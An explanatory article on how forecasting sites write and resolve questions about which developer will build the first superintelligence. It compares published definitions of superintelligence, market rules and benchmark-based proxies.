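# Resolution criteria for questions about the first superintelligence

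## What these questions ask and how forecasting questions are resolved

Resolution criteria are the written rules a forecasting site uses to decide which answer to a question was right. These sites collect probability estimates from many people on events such as elections or rocket launches, and afterward reward the people whose estimates were closest. Since at least 2020, some questions have been about superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Others are about which company will be the first to build an AI of a given level.

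Questions about the first superintelligence can't be resolved with an official count, as election questions can. People disagree about how capable an AI has to be, what counts as the system, whose product it is if it descends from another company's model or was built by other AIs, and whether a company "developed" something it never expected to get. If the question writer doesn't settle these points in advance, someone has to settle them afterwards, when money and reputations are already at stake.

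### The parts of a question

Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. A question's title is only a short version of the question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tells writers to define each term in the criteria, name a source for the answer, work through edge cases, and put lengthy details in a section called the fine print. A background section gives context, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

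The guidelines include a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question is poorly worded if even a clairvoyant who could see the whole future couldn't give a definite answer. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that has trouble passing this test, because the author would first have to define a goal and find a way to tell one type from another. Questions about the first superintelligence have a similar problem, since a clairvoyant who could observe every computer in the world might still need to ask what the author meant by "developed".

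Every question also has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, which on Metaculus is often a guess. For questions about advanced AI, these dates can be decades apart. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025 and closes on 31 December 2075. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.) Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, since people have already forecast on the old wording. Criteria written in 2025 may therefore have to apply to the AI industry of the 2070s.

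After a question resolves, Metaculus scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome and by how long it stood. In Metaculus' worked example, a question runs for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster at 80% earns 14 points a day, a forecaster at 60% earns 5, and a forecaster at 20% loses points. The scoring is "proper", meaning that people do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. On a prediction market, the forecast is a price instead. Manifold, which uses a play currency called mana, pays one mana for each share in the correct answer and nothing for the others, so a trader who buys 100 shares at 75% risks 75 mana to collect 100.

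Annulment closes a question without an answer, leaves every forecast unscored and, on a market, returns the stakes. Since April 2023 Metaculus has used two labels for this. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, for instance because reports conflict. They resolve it as Annulled when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them, or when the question rested on an assumption that failed. A question about the first superintelligence could have either problem. A secret system would leave the facts unclear, while if other AIs built the system, the facts might be clear but the meaning of the question might not be.

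Metaculus has already annulled one question about the date of AGI, on which the forecast stood at May 2030. The question assumed that three AI labs would constrain capabilities before 2026, and a paired question assumed that they would not. The condition resolved No, so Metaculus kept only the second question open.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The resolver is the person, panel, vote or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question and moderators help edit it, but only the site's administrators can resolve it. The competition rules give Metaculus the final decision "at its sole discretion". Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Tracing which earlier systems a superintelligence was developed from would surely take longer. For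 roughly the top 1% of questions by potential impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to choose the answer that best fits the criteria.

On Manifold, a market's creator both writes its criteria and later resolves it, with wide freedom of judgement. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market.

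This freedom has led to some unusual ways of resolving questions. The creator of Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* will recognise a superintelligence by Justice Potter Stewart's criterion from a US Supreme Court obscenity case, "I know it when I see it". Another Manifold market relies on polls in which users vote on whether superintelligence exists, without being given a definition. An AI manages Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* and searches the web for evidence.

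Polymarket and Kalshi, which The Information describes as the two biggest prediction markets, take real money. Every Polymarket market has preset rules, and the site warns traders that the rules, not the title, define how it resolves. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, each winning share pays $1. If traders dispute two proposals in a row, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. The procedure in Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* is more centralised. Each contract's terms name a source of information, and Kalshi uses it to determine the outcome. For one AI contract, Kalshi named LMSys, a group that ranks chatbots by users' votes, as the source. It defined an organisation as "a group that has created a large language model", which works well enough while each model on the list carries one firm's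 name.

These two markets are probably about announcements because they need a source that can be checked. A Kalshi market, which the trading site Solflare lists as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, resolves Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, although the title mentions only achievement. OpenAI is also the source that verifies the announcement. The market would therefore resolve Yes if OpenAI announced AGI prematurely, but not if it achieved AGI and kept it secret. The title of the equivalent Polymarket market, which appears in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, makes the announcement condition explicit.

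### Live questions and their forecasts

In 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance of developing the first AGI, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, Anthropic had moved into second place, with 78 forecasters giving Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. Metaculus displayed these later figures beside a separate question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which resolved No. The number of forecasters had reached 98 by October. Two neighbouring questions cover only the kind of group that will develop the first AGI. Metaculus users then gave an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project.

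The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be…* (casens, 2021) asks how long after a weak form of AGI the first superintelligent AI will be created. It names no developer and closes in 2150. The median forecast was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months a year later, when the middle half of the combined forecast from 357 forecasters ran from 8.45 to 117 months. A similar question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be…* (Barnett, 2020), concerns a superintelligent oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its median was 22.4 months in October 2025.

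These forecasts do not fit together very well. In October 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027. Adding their median forecast of 28.1 months from then to the first superintelligent AI gives January 2030. Yet the median date for the first "general" AI system, without "weakly", was November 2030, ten months after the implied date for superintelligence. This calculation is crude because medians do not simply add, and with long right-hand tails like these the combined median would probably be later. The questions also drew different groups of forecasters, with about 1,900 people on the general AI question. Still, each question has its own criteria, and a reader who compares only the titles can easily get the order of events wrong.

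Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible for…* is the closest thing to a question about who builds a superintelligence. It asks who developed the AI that wiped out humanity. In May 2026 Anthropic stood at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google DeepMind at 35%, which total more than 100% because several answers can resolve Yes. The question's creator wrote clauses for systems built by other AIs and systems derived from earlier models, which most question writers don't attempt. The prices deserve little weight because only nine people had traded, they used play money, and no one would be alive to collect a payout.

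Prediction markets also cover some narrower events. Of the markets discussed here, only Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* is about superintelligence itself. Its creator defines superintelligence as surpassing human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

| Event | Market | Date of prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi, from Solflare | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
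| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket, from ClearMarket | June 2026 | 12% |
| A named laboratory announces AGI before 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | OpenAI 12%, Anthropic 11%, xAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10% |
| Superintelligence exists before 2031 | Manifold | April 2025 | 33% |

None of these questions is about which developer will build the first superintelligence, and combining their forecasts doesn't give an answer. Alphabet's 33.1% is its chance of reaching AGI first, and if the median forecast is right, rivals would then have more than two years to overtake the winner before superintelligence arrives.

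### One sentence, five parts

If somebody wrote the missing question, the resolver would have to decide whether a sentence of the form "X developed the first superintelligence" is true, which would require five separate decisions.

"Superintelligence" needs a threshold, a level of ability that an AI either reaches or does not. "Virtually all domains" is a start, but it doesn't specify how many domains an AI may fail in or which humans it has to beat. The definition also has to specify what counts as the system that crosses the threshold. That could be a file of trained weights (the numbers that training produces), the weights plus the software that gives them tools and memory, or a thousand copies working together.

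Deciding which system was first requires a date for each one. That date could be the day training ended, the day someone measured the result, or the day the public learned of it. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* requires the winner both to achieve human-level AGI and to be the first to reveal it publicly. A laboratory that achieved it first but kept it secret would therefore lose to one that achieved it later and demonstrated it publicly.

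X stands for the developer, and the criteria need some way to choose one when several firms contributed. Finally, the criteria need to specify what a firm must have done to count as developing a superintelligence, and whether it must have meant to do it. One commenter on the Manifold market about language models argued that humans will build an AGI, which will then build the superintelligence. If so, it is unclear who X would be.

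### Alder, Birch and Cedar

An invented case shows how these parts can be separate. A company called Alder trains a base model, which people can use to make other models or products, and publishes its weights for anyone to use. A second company, Birch, trains Alder's model further. Birch then runs many copies of the resulting model as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and has them work on improving one of its own products.

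During that work, the agents build a successor model. A second and a third follow, and the third passes the threshold for superintelligence. Neither Alder nor Birch expected this. A third company, Cedar, may have had a stronger system earlier, but it never released one, and outsiders cannot tell whether it existed.

Alder, Birch, the agents and Cedar could each be named as the developer of the first superintelligence. Alder's model was the starting point, but Alder had no part in what Birch did next. Birch trained the version that became the agents, but the task it gave them was to improve a product. The agents built the superintelligence, but a forecaster can't choose them if the question offers only companies as answers. If Cedar's system was real, it may have come first.

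## Competing definitions of superintelligence

To confirm that the third successor model in the Birch case is a superintelligence, a resolver needs a threshold, and published definitions differ widely on where to set it. Under the loosest definition, a program that plays only Go could qualify. One of the strictest requires an AI to outperform tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work on a problem.

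### Good and Bostrom

An early definition comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. His argument depended on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Read literally, the definition is very strict, because a machine would not meet it if even one living person could match the machine at a single intellectual activity, such as writing comic novels.

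The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worded his definition of superintelligence in several ways. His late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a phrase that also appears in Manifold's market on superintelligence before 2031. His essay for the website Edge again uses the best human brains as the comparison, but in every significant cognitive domain.

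If a question cites only "Bostrom's definition", the resolver must decide whether human performance in the 2014 version means that of an ordinary adult or that of the best specialist in each field. An AI could meet the first standard well before the second.

The book also describes three forms of superintelligence. According to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. It could be no cleverer than an average person, as long as it did a century of thinking in about a week. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, it is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks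 that humans can't manage in practice. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) uses these forms to argue that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. It defines AGI as more general than a human, since humans can't learn many of the tasks that machines can. Such an AGI could run faster than a person, work as a group and do things no human can, so it would already have all three forms of superintelligence. On this definition, the Metaculus question about how many months will separate a weak AGI from the first superintelligence would make sense only because of the word "weak", since the answer for a full AGI would be zero.

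### From the best human to the largest organisation

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, defines a superintelligence as an AI that is better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI must beat the best chess player at chess and the best tax lawyer at tax law, but it does not have to beat groups of people working together.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds what large collectives of human experts can do on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It measures a collective by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it could recruit from the whole human population, whether the result came from one member or from all of them. One example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years,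 with the technology and textbooks available in 2010. The AI must reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

Even at the low end, say 20,000 experts, the human side has 200,000 person-years, about the scale of a whole research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling an AI superintelligent once it could do as well alone as with a large group of people. They decided against this definition, partly because that bar could be much higher and partly because the AI would still need people to direct it towards results they find useful. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can perform.

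*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines superintelligence as an AI system that outperforms 100% of humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is the general version of "Superhuman", the top level of a scale that rates AI systems by performance and generality. The lower levels are "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (at least the 99th). Each level also has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks.

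The scale has some gaps that matter for a forecasting question. Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks make up the wide range, and they propose no benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also points out that there is no set procedure for changing the levels, and that choosing benchmarks, certifying systems and revising the scale all remain tied to the institution that wrote it, Google DeepMind. The paper does not take this as evidence of bias, but the tie is awkward for a market on which developer reaches superintelligence first, because DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the favourites.

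### The Legg-Hutter measure

All these definitions compare machines with people. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to measure intelligence without reference to humans at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

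$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

π stands for the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses actions. The environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent earns a reward when it is right, so with fair coins its best policy is to guess one every time. Games, puzzles and jobs fit this pattern if someone can express success as a reward.

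V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite and avoids a separate decision about how to weight early rewards against late ones. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and the large sigma means that the formula adds up the agent's results across all of them.

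The remaining term, 2 to the power of −K(μ), is the weight of each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros, for example, has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable.

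The result, Υ, is a single score, and specialized systems do badly on it. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a high V for chess, but chess has a small weight because its rules take a fair amount of description, and Deep Blue's V is low nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This program is poor at chess but learns simple regularities in almost any environment.

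This makes the measure a good definition of generality but a poor basis for resolving a question. K is not computable, meaning no program can work it out for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. The weights also poorly reflect what most people care about. An office with colleagues, deadlines and spreadsheets takes much longer to describe than chess, so a complete failure at office work would hardly affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which the weights are based on.

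Even with an exact score, a resolver couldn't decide whether an agent is superintelligent, because the formula doesn't set a threshold. Genewein and colleagues see this as an advantage. They use the measure loosely, as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum, and conclude that they don't need a precise threshold. That is reasonable in a report about how AI might develop, but a market needs a threshold to determine which side to pay.

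### Four choices in the wording

Most of the disagreement is about which humans the AI must beat, at how many kinds of task, by how much, and whether any of the tasks are physical. The margin is hard to put in a table because most authors describe it with an adverb instead of a number.

| Definition | Whom the AI must beat | Breadth | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Not included |
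| Bostrom's 2014 book | "Humans", without saying which | Virtually all domains of interest | Not included |
| AI 2027 | The best human at each task | Every cognitive task | Not included |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human | A wide range of tasks | Not required |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | Unclear |
| Legg and Hutter | Nobody | All computable environments | Included in principle |

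Which system counts as the first superintelligence can depend on whether the definition compares it with individuals or organisations. Suppose Birch's second successor model beats every individual at every desk job, but a well-run aircraft manufacturer still designs better aeroplanes. Under AI 2027's definition, the second model is a superintelligence. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, Birch's third model might be the first to qualify, but if it also lost to the manufacturer, another company's system could be first.

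It also matters whether the humans can use AI. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest that it may depend on the task. For example, they would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. But if the humans can use any AI, their performance improves whenever AI does. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer, so they limit the humans to 2010 technology. This keeps the standard stable, which is valuable for a question that stays open for fifty years. However, nobody in 2060 will be able to assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010, so the resolver would have to imagine how those experts would have done.

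The difference between "all" and "virtually all" tasks matters because an AI that fails at one task in a hundred can meet the second standard but not the first. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that *Levels of AGI* treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. A question writer could use a scale like that to set a required breadth between playing Go and doing every task.

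The margin is the vaguest of the four. Good wrote "far", and Bostrom has used "much", "greatly" and "vastly", all without a number. The top of the *Levels of AGI* scale has no margin, so a system that beat the best human by a hair at every task would reach it. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper in game theory, goes lower still. Its "superhuman" AI has to beat a rational human player in at least one game and never lose to that player in any other, so it could tie in all games but one. (Human experts must also judge that its play is never below average.)

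*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a numerical test of how far an AI outperforms experts, but a small lead can pass it if there are enough tasks. The paper groups tasks into families and compares the AI with a panel of experts in each one. It divides the average gap between them by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much the average might vary by chance, and suggests 2 as the score to reach. Reaching that score shows that the AI's lead is probably real, but not that it is large. If the AI averages one point more than the experts on a 100-point scale, and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, the AI scores 0.5 and fails with 25 tasks in the family, but scores 2 and passes with 400.

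Defining superintelligence by IQ works no better. A small Manifold market, *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?*, offered thresholds from human level up to 2,280, and none of the numerical options was above 12%. IQ scores rank people against other people, so it's unclear what a score of 2,280 would mean.

Physical tasks get less attention. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skills make a system more general but shouldn't be required, partly because robotics has lagged behind. The Kardashev-style scale requires near-perfect scores for embodiment, its term for acting through a body. Genewein and colleagues write of "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity", which seems to include surgery and plumbing, although they describe AGI in terms of "cognitive" tasks and leave forecasts about robotics out of their report. If a question used their sentence as its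 criteria, people would probably dispute whether a system that couldn't do physical work qualified as a superintelligence.

### A Go champion, a theorem prover and ten thousand agents

Of the hard cases, a champion Go program is the easiest to classify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says superhuman performance has been convincingly demonstrated at Go, chess and protein structure prediction. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree that AlphaGo, the company's Go program, is superhuman at Go, but rule it out as a superintelligence because it is limited to that one domain. Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, rate AlphaGo only as Virtuoso, one level below its successor AlphaZero, but they too consider it narrow.

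Some forecasters would count a system as superintelligent even if it excelled in only a limited set of domains. A user called firstuserhere argued for this view in the comments on a Manifold market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, which is about whether the first superintelligence will become more powerful than any government before a second one exists. Superintelligences, the user argued, need not be general or all of one kind. One might generalise across a hundred domains and another across a different, partly overlapping set, and both would count. Jacy Anthis, whose published predictions the market is based on, replied that superintelligence is a subset of AGI. If vast superiority in a single domain were enough, Anthis wrote, people would need "a lot of ad hoc exceptions" to keep existing AIs from qualifying.

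Anthis is surely right that excelling in a single domain is not enough, since otherwise a market on the first superintelligence would have to resolve to IBM for Deep Blue. But firstuserhere's example involved hundreds of domains, and Anthis accepted that superintelligences could differ and that specialisation affects the odds. A later comment raised the more basic problem that it is very hard to say where one domain ends and another begins. A system that excels only at mathematics is narrow if mathematics is one domain, but starts to look fairly broad if algebra, geometry and probability are separate domains.

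The mathematics results of 2026 make this a practical problem. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also cite a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Specialists had worked on both problems for years. On these tasks, AI has outdone every individual mathematician and arguably the whole research field, a group about as large as the one Genewein and colleagues have in mind. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

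Suppose a model with these abilities fails at some ordinary office tasks, such as keeping track of a project that runs for months or avoiding a mistake that a colleague corrected last week. This is quite plausible, since Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear weaknesses of today's models. Good's definition and AI 2027's would exclude the model for a single failure of this kind, however many theorems it had proved. Bostrom's would allow a few failures, but weak planning affects many fields, so it might exclude the model too. The Legg-Hutter score is an average, so in principle strength in one environment can make up for weakness in another.

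*Levels of AGI* gives two tests for whether a system has reached a given level, and they can conflict. Morris and colleagues write that finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it hasn't reached the level. They also write that a system which passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level can, for practical purposes, be assumed to have reached it. A model that passed 95% of the tasks but failed five simple ones would meet both conditions. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual humans are uneven too. They decline to choose a number, so a question writer would have to choose one.

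Ten thousand copies of a model, each about as capable as a good professional, could come close to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence without satisfying AI 2027's definition. If the copies count as one system, they will beat any individual at work that can be divided up, such as checking a million contracts, but they may do no better than one copy at a task that depends on a single good idea. Whether they count as one system is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

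The 10,000 agents are less impressive when compared with a large organisation. To do in one year what 20,000 experts do in ten, they would have to complete 200,000 person-years of work, or 20 expert-years each, even if they lost no time to coordination. *Keep the Future Human* describes a "bare baseline" for superintelligence as a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand of those would do the work of at least a million experts. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of their combined ability on its own, and a question that specified only the number would be easy to satisfy with a large enough budget.

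### Whether anyone can decide

Some computer scientists have argued that no definition will help, because no procedure can determine whether a machine is superintelligent. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) wrote mainly about whether people could control such a machine, but added that people may not even know when one has arrived. They based this claim on a result from computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't compute.

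Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly sort all programs by such a property.

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is superintelligent. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, runs a known superintelligence. The new program would display superintelligence only if T stops, so the algorithm would reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues set out this construction for a program that harms humans,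 and apply Rice's theorem directly to superintelligence.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes that last step. Rice's theorem covers only properties determined by a program's inputs and outputs, and Fox thinks intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. Two programs with identical outputs could then differ in intelligence, and the theorem would not apply. Fox concludes that nobody has shown the question to be undecidable, and that nobody can settle it without a more formal definition of intelligence.

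The dispute matters less for a forecasting site than it seems to. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. As Fox notes, it does not prevent anyone from reaching the right answer about a particular program, and a resolver has only one model or a few to judge. If the criteria define superintelligence as passing 500 specified tasks with an hour for each, the resolver can run the model for up to 500 hours and mark the answers. The time limit also avoids the halting problem, because a program that hasn't finished within the hour fails the task. Like a test given to job applicants, this one can't guarantee performance on tasks it doesn't include.

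### The best models of 2026

Under the definition that Anthis rejected, superintelligence arrived with Deep Blue in 1997 at the latest, and today's models qualify many times over. Under nearly all definitions that require generality, neither Deep Blue nor today's models qualify.

The best current models fail Good's test and AI 2027's because people still do some intellectual work better. They fail Bostrom's general definition less clearly, since "virtually all" allows for exceptions, but their trouble with long tasks and learning on the job affects too many fields to count as an exception. Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" even for AGI, which by their terms puts superintelligence much further off. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging, the lowest level of AGI. That rating is out of date, but today's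 models still don't reach the top level, which requires outperforming everyone across a wide range of tasks. The Kardashev-style scale excludes any model without a capable body. The Legg-Hutter measure cannot be used to classify them, because nobody can compute the score and there is no threshold to compare it with.

Bostrom's collective form is the hardest to apply. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects that performs far better "across many very general domains" than "any current cognitive system". "Many" is a lower bar than "virtually all", and "current" has no date. If it means 2014, when the book came out, the definition compares a large team of today's agents with the companies and universities of that year, and someone could seriously argue that the team already meets the standard in mathematics and software. If "current" means the day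 of resolution, the team also has to outperform rival teams of agents, and a superintelligence that arrived alongside an equally good competitor would not count.

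## Turning a definition into something observable

A resolver who accepts one of these definitions still has to find out whether a particular system meets it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply that definition, the resolver would have to list the kinds of valuable work, decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and compare the system with people at each kind. Definitions of superintelligence are even harder to apply. AI 2027's definition covers every cognitive task, and no number of successes can prove that a system would never fail at one.

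Question writers therefore rely on an observable proxy, usually a list of tests, an announcement, a poll, or a measurable effect on the economy. A system that isn't superintelligent may satisfy the proxy, and a superintelligence may fail to. Companies and traders can also try to game it.

### Lists of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when the first general AI system will arrive, and each resolves according to a list of tests. The easier question requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do. Its criteria appear in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The harder question lists four tasks that at least some humans can do, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its wording.

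Both lists start with a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The easier list includes the Winograd challenge, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The harder list includes MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and APPS, a collection of programming problems. Metaculus rules only on each list as a whole, so whether any single condition has been met is a matter of judgement.

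| List | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Plausible for current models, but the Loebner contest no longer runs |
| Easier | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd challenge | Almost certainly met |
| Easier | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score almost certainly met, training limit doubtful |
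| Easier | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Unclear |
| Harder | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Apparently not demonstrated |
| Harder | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | Apparently not demonstrated |
| Harder | Average at least 90% on MMLU | Met |
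| Harder | Solve at least 90% of interview-level APPS problems with the first program it writes | Probably within reach, but rarely tested |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, and newer models passed 90% later that year. The APPS condition is less certain because developers now use other programming tests. GPT-4 solved only about 22% of APPS problems, but today's models program far better, and the main obstacle may be errors in the problems. The model car will probably be the last condition met. In early December 2026, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an estimate of 15 April 2030 for meeting the whole harder list.

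The MMLU condition has also changed. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average, but the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, saved in March 2026, requires only the average. A system that scored 100% in 50 subjects and 30% in the other seven, barely better than guessing among four options, would average 91% and meet the newer condition. It would fail under Manifold's text, even though the Manifold market is supposed to resolve the same way as the Metaculus question.

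A system could pass either list without being general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still qualify. The market resolves Yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI. A rough guide is whether anything fundamental would prevent the system from running a company or developing new medicines. The price was 76%, though only seven people had traded. To guard against this problem, both Metaculus lists require a "unified" system, one that can explain its answers on a test or describe what it sees during a game, instead of several specialised programs stuck together. That clause excludes less than it did in 2020, because a language model can now run a separate robot-control program and talk fluently about what the robot is doing.

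A very capable system could also fail. Birch's third successor model might beat every specialist at every desk job, but it couldn't assemble the car unless someone gave it a suitable robot. To pass the Turing test, it would have to hide most of its abilities, since a judge who asked for the product of two twelve-digit numbers would expect a human to take a while. The SAT condition is even odder, because a system that has read more is more likely to break it. A model trained on much of the public web has probably read more than ten SAT exams.

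Sometimes the only obstacle is that nobody runs the test. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet 500 mana on No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" clause. Current models could probably learn the game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. But ARC-AGI-3 isn't on the list of required tests, and a laboratory has little commercial reason to spend time on an Atari game from 1984. This may help explain why, in June 2026, Metaculus displayed a range from November 2026 to March 2032 for the easier question, even though its tasks are supposed to be easy for a typical graduate.

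A test score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or other copies to work with. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), the scaffold raised the score from 30.16% without changing the model's weights. It preserved memory when the model ran out of room for text, and included a supervisor that watched for repeated failures and pushed the model towards another strategy. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected a few hours later that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, so its result was not a perfect score on the benchmark. Criteria that require "100% on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore leave the resolver to decide which games count and how much extra software a system may use.

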